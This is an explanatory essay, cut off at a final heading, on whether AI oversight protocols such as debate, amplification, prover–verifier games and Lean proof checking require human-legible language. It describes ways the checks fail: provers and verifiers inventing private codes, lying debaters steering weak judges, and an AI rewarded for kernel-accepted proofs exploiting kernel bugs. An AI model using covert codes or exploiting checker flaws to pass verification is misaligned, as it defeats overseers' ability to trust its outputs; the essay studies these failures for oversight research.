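# Human-legible language as a hidden requirement of AI oversight protocols

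## What do debate, amplification and prover–verifier training ask an AI system to say?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can work out more, than the people responsible for them. Developers shape much of a model's behaviour through human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. This method depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need so long to confirm that such a contract achieves what the client wanted that rating even one is impractical. Some tasks are harder still to rate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei,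 2018) describes economic policy and the security of a large computer network as "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to grade it.

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a weaker judge supervises a stronger system. Debate, amplification and the prover–verifier game share the idea that AI systems should supply what the judge needs. In the contract case, a second system trained to find flaws could pick out a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly decide whether those lines defeat the client's purpose. This works because the lawyer can read both the lines and the complaint about them. Language models learn from human text, so nobody has to arrange for their output to be readable, but all three protocols still require readable output, each at a different point.

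### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define the game in five steps:

1. Two AI agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training makes each agent maximise its chance of winning.

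The running example for debate is a question about where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali looks better until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line of argument until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind, so the judge never considers every reason for and against the two places.

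Later versions make this narrowing more explicit. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debaters who zoom in on flaws in each other's arguments until what remains is simple enough for a human to judge directly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which human judges rule only on this final sub-problem, the leaf claim. The design depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a judge with limited computing power can settle questions far harder than it could solve alone, but they treat whether the assumption holds for human judges as an empirical question.

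Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a weaker model as the judge and shows it the problem, the proposed answer and a critic's argument. After training, the system can stop at step 2 and answer without a debate. Buhl and colleagues would still continue debates and retraining during deployment, in case the system's behaviour drifts.

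In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues consider giving each debater access to the other's activations from earlier turns, meaning the numbers inside its network. The debaters could then learn about each other without language, but the judge would still need readable statements.

### Amplification

In amplification a person answers a hard question with the help of copies of a model. Suppose the question Q is which of two designs for a public transit system is better. The person thinks of a subquestion that would help, such as how the total costs compare, and a copy of the model returns a subanswer. After a fixed number of such exchanges the person composes a final answer A. Christiano and colleagues store the record as a transcript,

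(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A),

and use it for training in two ways. A second model, the human predictor, learns from the transcripts to ask subquestions and combine subanswers as the person did. The predictor then takes the person's place and produces many more pairs of Q and A, from which the main model learns to go from question to answer in one step.

At the start the model answers at random, so the person correctly answers only the questions they could have answered alone. The model learns to copy those simple answers. With the model's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, the model learns those answers too, and the cycle repeats. Dividing a question into subquestions has to help the person, but it can be inefficient. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the theoretical limit of the imitation-based version as a massive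 tree of humans consulting one another.

In amplification, the person writes as well as reads, and the model has to understand what the person is asking, whereas a debate judge can get by with reading. The subanswers also matter more than a debater's statements, because Christiano and colleagues have no outside measure of a good answer. The goal is implicit in how the person combines the subanswers, for example in how much extra cost the person will accept for a more useful transit line. A person who cannot read the subanswers therefore can neither tell the model what to aim for nor check it.

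### Prover–verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on grade-school math problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. It earned reward for convincing solutions that were correct when it was the "helpful" prover and wrong when it was the "sneaky" prover. A smaller model, the verifier, read each solution and estimated whether the answer was right. Training alternated between the two models so that the verifier kept encountering new attempts to fool it.

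The ideal outcome has two properties. The prover produces a solution π(x) to problem x, and the verifier gives it a score v from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept).

- Completeness: for every problem x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ from the same family of models and every x, if π′(x) is incorrect then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Neural networks will not meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues look for approximations. They call the prover legible to the verifier when both conditions hold well enough, which means a judge can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones by reading them. The small verifier stands in for a person, the reader they ultimately care about.

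| Protocol | What someone must read | Who reads it | What fails if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Both answers and the statements about them, down to the leaf claim | A human judge, or a model that predicts human verdicts | The verdict no longer tracks which side is right, so training stops favouring the truth |
| Amplification | The person's subquestions and the model's subanswers | The model reads the former; the person, or the human predictor, reads the latter | The combined answer is no better than the person's own, and the model has nothing further to learn from it |
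| Prover–verifier game | The written solution | A smaller model during training, and people afterwards | The judge cannot separate helpful solutions from sneaky ones, and acceptance says nothing about correctness |

### A channel, a shared meaning and a capable judge

Being "readable" requires three conditions that can fail separately. A channel must carry messages from the system to the judge, the system and judge must attach the same meaning to those messages, and the judge must be able to check the leaf claims.

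Human language supplies both the channel for messages and most of their shared meaning, so the two are easy to confuse. They are partly separate in the debate protocol that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, where one debater writes subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. Numbers work well as a channel, but the judge can interpret 0.3 only because it is attached to a sentence the judge understands. The board game Go separates them further. Irving and colleagues point out that two copies of a Go program can "debate" the best move by playing the game out, after which a novice can count the score. The board carries the messages and the rules fix their meaning, without any sentences passing between player and judge.

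A judge and the debaters can also share meaning only in part. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a very long proof that has narrowed to one inference: forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and so the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that the conclusion follows, provided both debaters accept the premises. The judge understands "is", "unique" and "left adjoint of" only by their role in the logic. It is doubtful how far this approach extends. Irving and colleagues concede that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways nobody can formalise, and that debates about such concepts will be hard. Even ordinary words can mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets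 it, so a debate may verify the right proposition and still leave the judge with a biased impression.

Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), argue that a good judge can test arguments for consistency and against facts a human can check, and so can follow arguments the judge could never have invented. They also suspect that debate amplifies a judge's weaknesses if the judge's ability is below some threshold. Recent results suggest that fluency in the language is not enough to put a judge above that threshold. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries made human judges more accurate, but the effect on weaker AI judges was mixed, although they too could read every word. In one configuration, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's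 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall was not statistically significant by conventional standards.

Careful design can reduce how much the judge has to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organiser checks one at random against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI system replies. The check only requires comparing two entries, which anyone can do, even someone who could not audit the whole schedule in one pass.

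### The message and the computation behind it

The organiser in that example learns nothing about how the AI system built the schedule. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' model, the system produces each message from the dialogue so far and a private state, such as its weights and any documents it has retrieved, and the person sees only the message. All three protocols separate the public message, which is the argument, subanswer or solution the system gives the judge, from the private computation the system does beforehand. Any chain of thought, the text a language model writes for itself while working on a problem, is also private unless the protocol asks the judge to rule on it.

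An argument can be useful even if it has no connection to the private computation that produced the answer. Someone can prove that 8,633 is not a prime number by writing 89 × 97. The reader can check this by multiplying, whether the factors came from a clever algorithm, a lucky guess or a table. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explainability from legibility. An explanation, in their usage, describes the model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was correct. A legible solution lets the reader verify the result, regardless of how the model got there. Either can exist without the other. Zhang and colleagues call legibility in this sense "verifiability without transparency". They prefer it because a model's account of its own reasoning can sound plausible and still misdescribe the process that produced the answer.

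Legible messages may fall short of the standard in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which is feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all the reasons behind an output. That standard seems to require explanations. Debate goes some way towards meeting it, because an opponent who knows of a harmful clause in a contract can win by pointing it out. But the debate may not reveal why the drafting system included the clause. The reason hardly matters for deciding whether to sign, but it matters a good deal for predicting what the system will do next. Because legible messages do not reveal motives, Buhl and colleagues need further assumptions in their safety argument, including evidence that the debaters are not holding back winning strategies during training.

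Some experiments do not separate the message from the computation. Kirchner and colleagues trained the model's chain of thought to be legible, so the same text served as both its working and its finished solution. They list this as a limitation because it may have reduced accuracy, and they suggest having one model reason in any form while a second turns the result into a readable proof.

In the original debate paper, Irving and colleagues write that their "eventual goal is natural language debate". This goal applies only to the agents' public messages. They stress that debate "does not restrict the structure of the agents" in their private computation, because a safe method that ruled out the strongest designs would lose to unsafe ones. They compare this freedom to that of Go programs, whose networks look nothing like the tree of possible games. Amplification allows the same freedom. Christiano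 and colleagues expect that the trained model may solve a task in a totally different way from the person's breakdown into subquestions.

The language requirement was partly explicit from 2018, but the source of an agent's ability to meet it is less visible. An agent of any structure may enter a debate if it can produce relevant sentences that a human judge understands. In 2018 dialogue systems were so poor that natural-language debate had to remain a goal. By 2025 Buhl and colleagues could start from a pre-trained model, with a language model as their example, and use debate only to fine-tune it. Such a model already provides the communication channel and most of the shared meaning. These were never complete, however. Kirchner and colleagues restrict their method to domains where people can justify conclusions in natural language, and give face recognition as a case where people mostly cannot.

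### Systems that come without language

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines the current paradigm by the scaling of computation and data, learning and search, and algorithmic innovation, without mentioning language. A system that learned in the same way from something other than human text would still fit that definition, yet it could not take part in a debate. Oversight therefore needs a different definition of where the current paradigm ends. Here, a successor paradigm means a way of building advanced AI whose systems do not come out of training able to use human language themselves.

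This leaves out a nearer development, latent reasoning, in which a model carries its reasoning from step to step as vectors instead of words. If such a model still writes its messages in ordinary sentences, only its private computation has changed. DeepMind considered a change of paradigm unlikely in the near term because existing methods have a large lead in expertise and capital and it saw no mature rival. It also accepted that many of its safety plans would no longer be appropriate if the paradigm did change.

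A successor paradigm could take either of two forms. The system might have no language and produce only outputs such as moves, control signals or designs. It can still send these to the judge as messages, but they have a shared meaning only where something outside the system fixes it, as the rules do in Go. Or a separate model might be trained to translate the system's internal states or outputs into sentences. The judge then has text to read again, but whether the text means what it appears to mean depends on whether the translation conveys what the original state or output represents.

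## Do these protocols work without natural language?

These protocols can work without natural language, and the evidence dates back to the earliest work on them. The main theorem about debate concerns strings of bits, the first debate experiment used pixels, and the first amplification experiments used a small invented vocabulary of symbols. Researchers have since built prover–verifier games in which the prover sends pieces of an image or points in a graph. These cases also show what has to take the place of language.

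### The theorem behind debate

Irving and colleagues swap the human judge for an algorithm H, which reads the question q and whatever the debaters write and then outputs yes or no. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by the resources a computer needs to answer them, and three classes matter here:

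- P contains the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers come with a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may be much harder.
- PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves is one of them.

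Each extra turn in the debate lets the same judge settle harder questions. In the table, ∃x means "there is a string x" and ∀y means "for every string y".

| Statements by the debaters | The answer is yes if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The rest of the proof follows from a textbook theorem. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time H and a polynomial number of turns such that the answer is yes exactly when the formula in the last row is true. One debater, Alice, chooses the strings after each ∃, and the other, Bob, chooses the strings after each ∀. Alice has a winning reply to anything Bob writes if the formula is true, and Bob has a winning reply to anything Alice writes if it is false. With perfect play on both sides,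 Alice therefore wins exactly when the answer is yes.

This argument does not involve language. H has to process the strings quickly, but nobody has to find them meaningful. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) states that the messages "can in principle be arbitrary strings" and that the judge's procedure alone enforces whatever structure they have.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob points to one step whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps, and has to understand only one logical operation.

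In theory, even the second debater is optional. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses interactive proofs, an older method in which a verifier with access to random bits questions a single untrusted prover. Running the exchange σ times in parallel cuts the chance of accepting a false statement to 2^−σ, which is about one in a million for 20 runs.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, which no trained system does. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only", and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few checks as the mathematics allows. The theorem does show that a judge's weakness does not by itself make natural language necessary.

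### Counting primes

A scaled-down version of an example from Irving and colleagues shows the mechanism. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. In each round she must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, with the two counts adding up to her previous claim. Bob then picks a half where her count is wrong.

| Round | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob picks |
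|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8: four; 9–16: three | four; two | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–12: one; 13–16: two | one; one | 13–16 |
| 3 | 13–14: one; 15–16: one | one; none | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15: one; 16: none | none; none | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but when a total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, so she would have ended up defending a different false claim. If she had said six and split every range honestly, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

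The judge does some addition and tests one number. For a count of the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 halvings, whereas the best direct method that Irving and colleagues cite would need on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, about a quadrillion. The players exchange only counts and a choice of left or right.

The same halving settles disputes about a long simulation, provided the simulation is deterministic. If each step involves chance, Alice can choose the random outcomes herself so that every step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable. Bob then can't point to any single false step. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural debate for such cases.

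### Go moves and single pixels

When a game of Go is treated as a debate, the moves are the arguments. The value of an opening move depends on a tree of possible continuations far too large to show anyone. A game follows one path through that tree, and the path is good evidence about the rest only if both players are strong enough to punish each other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues suggest viewing AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, as a debate system with the rules of the game as the judge. A novice who saw the whole game would struggle to say which moves were mistakes, but the rules would still determine who won.

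Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw an image that the judge, a small neural network, could not see. One debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, six or four in total, and the judge picked the claimed digit that fitted those pixels better. The researchers had trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels. The debaters were untrained and chose each move using a search program that first tried 10,000 continuations.

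| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, claims fixed in advance | Debate, no claims fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The debate columns give the share of images on which the honest debater won. When claims were fixed in advance, the liar won if any of the nine false digits fooled the judge. Without that commitment, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so it could steer towards whichever false digit the pixels revealed so far favoured. With four pixels, this freedom removed most of the gain from debate.

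The remaining errors show how much a small vocabulary can limit an honest debater. The liar did best when passing off other digits as 8 or 9, such as a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. The natural way to show that a digit is not an 8 is to point at a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rule didn't allow this. A debater using English could have described the blank spot in half a sentence.

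Irving and colleagues also built a website where people play a similar game in words. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it with a judge who cannot see it. Each player may reveal one pixel. A player can say that a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and if that is false, the opponent can reveal a pixel that exposes it, so a single pixel can support a long chain of claims. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult, though they ran no formal test. The comparison suggests that words let the debaters make claims about far more of the image than they reveal, while the pixel lets them expose false claims.

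### Amplification in symbols

The amplification experiments of Christiano and colleagues dispensed with people as well as with sentences. They chose five algorithmic tasks:

- following an item through repeated applications of the same shuffle;
- working out the value of a variable in a chain of definitions;
- adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern;
- finding the distance between two points in a network;
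- finding the label attached to the tree that contains a given point.

Questions and answers were short strings of symbols. In most tasks, a pair of letters from a to h stood for one of up to 64 items.

In the shuffling task, the question of where an item ends up after 12 shuffles splits into two: where it is after six shuffles, and where six more take it from there. Repeated halving leads to a question about a single shuffle. The experimenters supplied the correct answers to these primitive questions, so the system never had to guess them. They also replaced the human with a hard-coded rule for splitting questions. When the subanswers contradicted each other, the rule could return a special "?" symbol to mark the result as inconclusive.

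The model learned all five tasks from these decompositions. It learned at most modestly more slowly than a model trained on correct answers and used about twice as much computation per question, but it needed far less supervision. Amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting rule, depending on the task, while ordinary supervised learning used tens of millions of labelled examples.

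This is good evidence that the training loop is stable when nobody supplies the final answers, but it is little evidence about human overseers. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They also did not show that a model could learn the messier way a person would split up such tasks, which they expected to take many more examples and perhaps a high-quality language model. The protocol could therefore still depend on language through the human predictor, even if the main model did not use it.

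### When the prover and the judge invent a code

In a game without language, the players can settle on a meaning of their own if nothing fixes what a message means, a problem the prime-counting debate avoids. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in a prover–verifier game for classifying images and other data. The prover, Merlin, selects a small part of the input, and the verifier, Arthur, must name the class from that part alone.

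If every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky, Merlin could send Arthur a patch of sea for each boat and a patch of sky for each island. Arthur would soon learn the code and classify every picture correctly. A human inspector would learn nothing about boats or islands from the patches, even though they are real pixels from the pictures, because only Merlin and Arthur know what they stand for.

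The remedy is to add an adversarial prover, Morgana, who tries to make Arthur name the wrong class. She can send a patch of sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". Arthur does not know who sent a patch and may answer "don't know", so he learns to give that answer for both sea and sky. Merlin then has to send something Morgana cannot find in pictures of the other class, such as part of the boat.

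Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census records, with a classifier meant to accept only men. Merlin could send one field per person and was penalised for sending "sex". When Arthur didn't have to resist Morgana, Merlin signalled a person's sex by sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women. This code failed when Arthur also had to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time. Merlin then went back to sending "sex" at a moderate penalty. At a higher penalty, Merlin no longer revealed it, and accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the classifier stopped discriminating by sex.

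They also prove a lower bound on how informative Merlin's selections are. Let ε_c be the rate at which Arthur fails on Merlin's selections and ε_s the rate at which Morgana fools him, each taken for whichever class is worse. The precision Pr is the chance that another example containing the selected feature belongs to the same class. Then

Pr ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B),

where B measures how unequal the two classes are in size and α how good Morgana is at finding Merlin's features compared with Merlin himself. The remaining term, κ, is high when a set of features crowds into a few examples of one class but spreads across many of the other, which leaves Morgana few chances to exploit it. If both error rates are 5% and κ, α and B all equal 1, precision is at least 90%. If κ is 6, the guarantee drops to 71%. This matters because there is currently no way to confirm that a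 dataset has a low κ. In tests on pairs of MNIST digits the bound always stayed below the measured precision, but it became very loose when Merlin could send only a few pixels.

Pixels also scale badly, and people find scattered pixels hard to interpret. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs the same game on concepts. A separate, frozen model first turns the image into a list of concepts, and the provers choose a few to show the verifier. This outperformed pixel-based games on complex images. One of the two concept extractors builds on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, so human language returned once the messages had to make sense to people. The game does not test whether the extractor described the image correctly.

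In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) have two agents argue over which class an image belongs to without a shared meaning for their arguments. The agents put forward learned visual features, and each decides for itself whether a feature counts for or against the prediction. In an illustrative dispute over a pizzeria, one agent mentions pineapple on the pizza as an objection, and the other, who likes pineapple, takes it as a recommendation. With properly trained classifiers, the agents ended in agreement on only 24% to 57% of images, depending on the classifier and dataset. Low agreement is not a problem for Kori and colleagues, who train the agents to disagree and want to explain a classifier, but a judge would find it hard to pick a winner when the same move can support either side.

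*Latent Debate* (2025) treats signals within a single model as arguments for and against an answer. People cannot read these signals, so the framework includes an interpreter that turns them into something like a yes-or-no label.

### Letting the judge ask questions

In a Merlin-Arthur game, the prover (Merlin) sends one message and the verifier (Arthur) decides whether to accept it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares this kind of game with protocols in which a neural verifier learns to question the prover over several rounds. In theory, the number of rounds and provers makes a large difference to which problems the verifier can check. With a single message from one prover, it can check only problems in NP. Several rounds with one prover extend this to PSPACE, the same class as debate, and two provers who cannot talk to each other extend it further.

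One of Hammond and Adam-Day's two experiments involved no language. The verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points each were the same graph drawn differently, and its network was limited so that it could not do this reliably alone. A simple strategy is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. With several rounds and one prover, the verifier learned to classify valid instances almost perfectly. Debate and the other protocols brought no improvement. The single-message protocol gave the verifier no chance to ask, and the strategy was harder to learn with two provers. Debate is in theory as powerful as the protocol that succeeded, so its failure here is a reason for caution about inferring practical promise from the PSPACE theorem.

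In their other experiment, which used text, GPT-4o tried to convince the smaller GPT-4o-mini that a Python program did or did not meet a written specification. Every protocol beat a verifier trained alone, and the two question-and-answer protocols gained the most, around 11%. With a modified training scheme, debate did particularly well at reducing the cases in which the verifier failed every time. The ranking of protocols thus depended at least as much on the task and the training method as on whether the messages were words.

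### What the successful games share

The non-linguistic games that gave a weak judge reliable answers have four features in common:

- Each move has a fixed meaning. A count refers to a range of numbers and a pixel to a position in the image. The sea-and-sky code shows what can happen otherwise.
- Players cannot fake the evidence. Pixels come from the real image, and primitive questions get true answers.
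- Players commit themselves before they know what they will need to defend. Alice has to stand by her counts, and the MNIST liar did far worse after naming a digit at the start.
- The dispute ends in a leaf claim the judge can check, such as whether 15 is prime.

Amplification needs less commitment than debate, because the model copies that answer subquestions are not competing to win an argument. The other features matter for all three protocols.

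Natural language gives words roughly fixed meanings, but it doesn't meet the protocols' other requirements. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), two models describe an image in words to a judge that cannot see it. The judge understands every sentence but can't check any of them against the image, and must rely on each debater to catch the other's made-up details. Evidence seems to matter a lot in text debates too. In the earlier work that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reviews, debate could beat a single AI adviser when debaters revealed parts of a passage the judge had not read. The advantage was smaller in mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images.

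### Which real questions look like this?

Some of these protocols already work without natural language. Companies often pay others to train or run their models and want to know that the work was done as ordered. *Verde* (2025) gives the same job to several providers. If two results differ, a referee uses binary search to find the first step at which the computations diverge, then repeats that step. Finding it among a million steps would take about 20 comparisons, and the client gets the right result as long as one provider is honest. Short commitments to the state of the program stop a provider from changing its account of the computation midway. All four features are present, and the messages don't need natural language. The procedure establishes that a provider ran the program correctly, but the program may still produce a dangerous model.

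*Refereed Learning* (2025) comes closer to addressing questions about the model itself, using two competing provers to help a verifier learn or test properties of a black box, such as an AI model that the verifier can only query. Here too, somebody first has to define the property precisely. Software with a complete formal specification can also be checked without natural language, since a computer can check a proof that the code meets the specification. But Hammond and Adam-Day chose their coding example on the assumption that many specifications cannot practically be formalized.

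Other questions have some of these features. A dispute over whether an intruder has entered a computer network might narrow to one line in a log. The line has a fixed format, and neither side can alter it if the log is secure, but the judge needs context to tell whether it records an attack or an administrator working late. Irving and colleagues point out a different difficulty with statistical claims. Debaters can argue about the average of a large dataset by halving it, as with the primes, but they then need to specify each subset in a way the judge understands.

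Questions of value are the hardest to settle without natural language. A dispute about two designs for a transit system could narrow to the length of one tunnel, which a judge could check on a plan. It could also narrow to whether a shorter journey is worth three years of construction noise for the people living above the tunnel. That question is just as narrow, but the judge can't settle it by measuring or counting, and someone has to describe what the noise would be like.

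## Can formal proofs or code take the place of language?

A formal proof can replace the argument that a judge would otherwise have to read, because a computer can check it. Someone still has to read the claim and agree that it is the one they care about. In mathematics this often leaves little to read, and in autumn 2026 it allowed people to accept a proof that nobody yet understood. There is far more to read when the question is about a contract, a plan or a report.

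### A program as the judge

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people and AI systems write mathematics as code. It keeps the statement of a theorem separate from the proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules of logic. The kernel rejects the proof if any step breaks these rules, so nobody has to follow the argument to check it.

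Having a proof checker verify an AI's formal proof amounts to a prover–verifier game with one message and a verifier that nobody trains. Persuasive wording has no effect on the verdict, and checking is fast. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one kernel checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

The most extreme case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after answering four questions about it in *Lean verification of the Riemann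 Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | Who or what answers it | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the intended theorem? | People | Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | A computer | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Comparison software | Two independent tools found a match |
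| Is every step valid? | Kernels | The official kernel and several independent ones accepted the proof |

Only the first question requires a mathematician. On the last question, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independently written kernel accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 a repository appeared with an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to a missing check in the kernel. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report. The false proof had also passed a week-old version of an independent kernel because of an unrelated bug in that version.

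An AI system that earns reward whenever the kernel accepts its proof also earns reward for finding such bugs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) writes that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. He adds that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have not held up.

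Lean's developers have responded by adding more kernels. Claude wrote one of them under heavy human supervision, along with a proof, checked by the official kernel, that the new kernel can never accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The developers then used AI to translate the new kernel into a second programming language, so that a bug in one compiler would be unlikely to affect both versions.

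### What the readable versions added

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is some fixed c above zero for which every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written paper, accompanied by a Lean proof, with an algorithm whose exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn for any such c.

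The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the Lean statement and confirmed that it expresses the intended result, since the weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

Szeider also calculated that, with the paper's own settings, the algorithm does no better than trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The paper did not mention this. The theorem is true, but the algorithm is useless in practice, which the Lean certificate does not show because the formal statement covers only what happens as n grows without limit.

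Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with weaker bounds. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. It also mentions a faster way to simulate a broad class of guess-and-check computations, a consequence that another researcher had noticed. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, though they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them. The site that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate refutation with its own Lean proof, labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

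Experts read the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture more quickly. The conjecture is about polynomials of degree d whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value stays between 0 and 1. If the value has variance v, flipping some variable must change the value, on average, by at least a fixed power of v/d. So on most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer.

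*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), using an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and that Lean accepted it. When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it.

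Those experts, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), wrote the readable version, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. It organises the argument around four main steps, connects each to earlier work and accepts weaker exponents to make the ideas clearer. A specialist can learn from it which parts are new and where else they might apply. Explanation also helped with a public misunderstanding. One computer scientist announced on X that the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy, and Aaronson explained that it rules out only one kind of speed-up, which he had never expected to exist. A proof-checking kernel could not have settled that disagreement, because both sides accepted the theorem.

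A person can check every line of a proof and still lack the intuition that a readable proof offers. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student verifying a difficult manuscript. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. An overseer can do without intuition if they only want to know whether a claim is true, but one who wants to know where a method will stop working, as Szeider did, usually needs an explanation they can read.

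### A correct proof of the wrong claim

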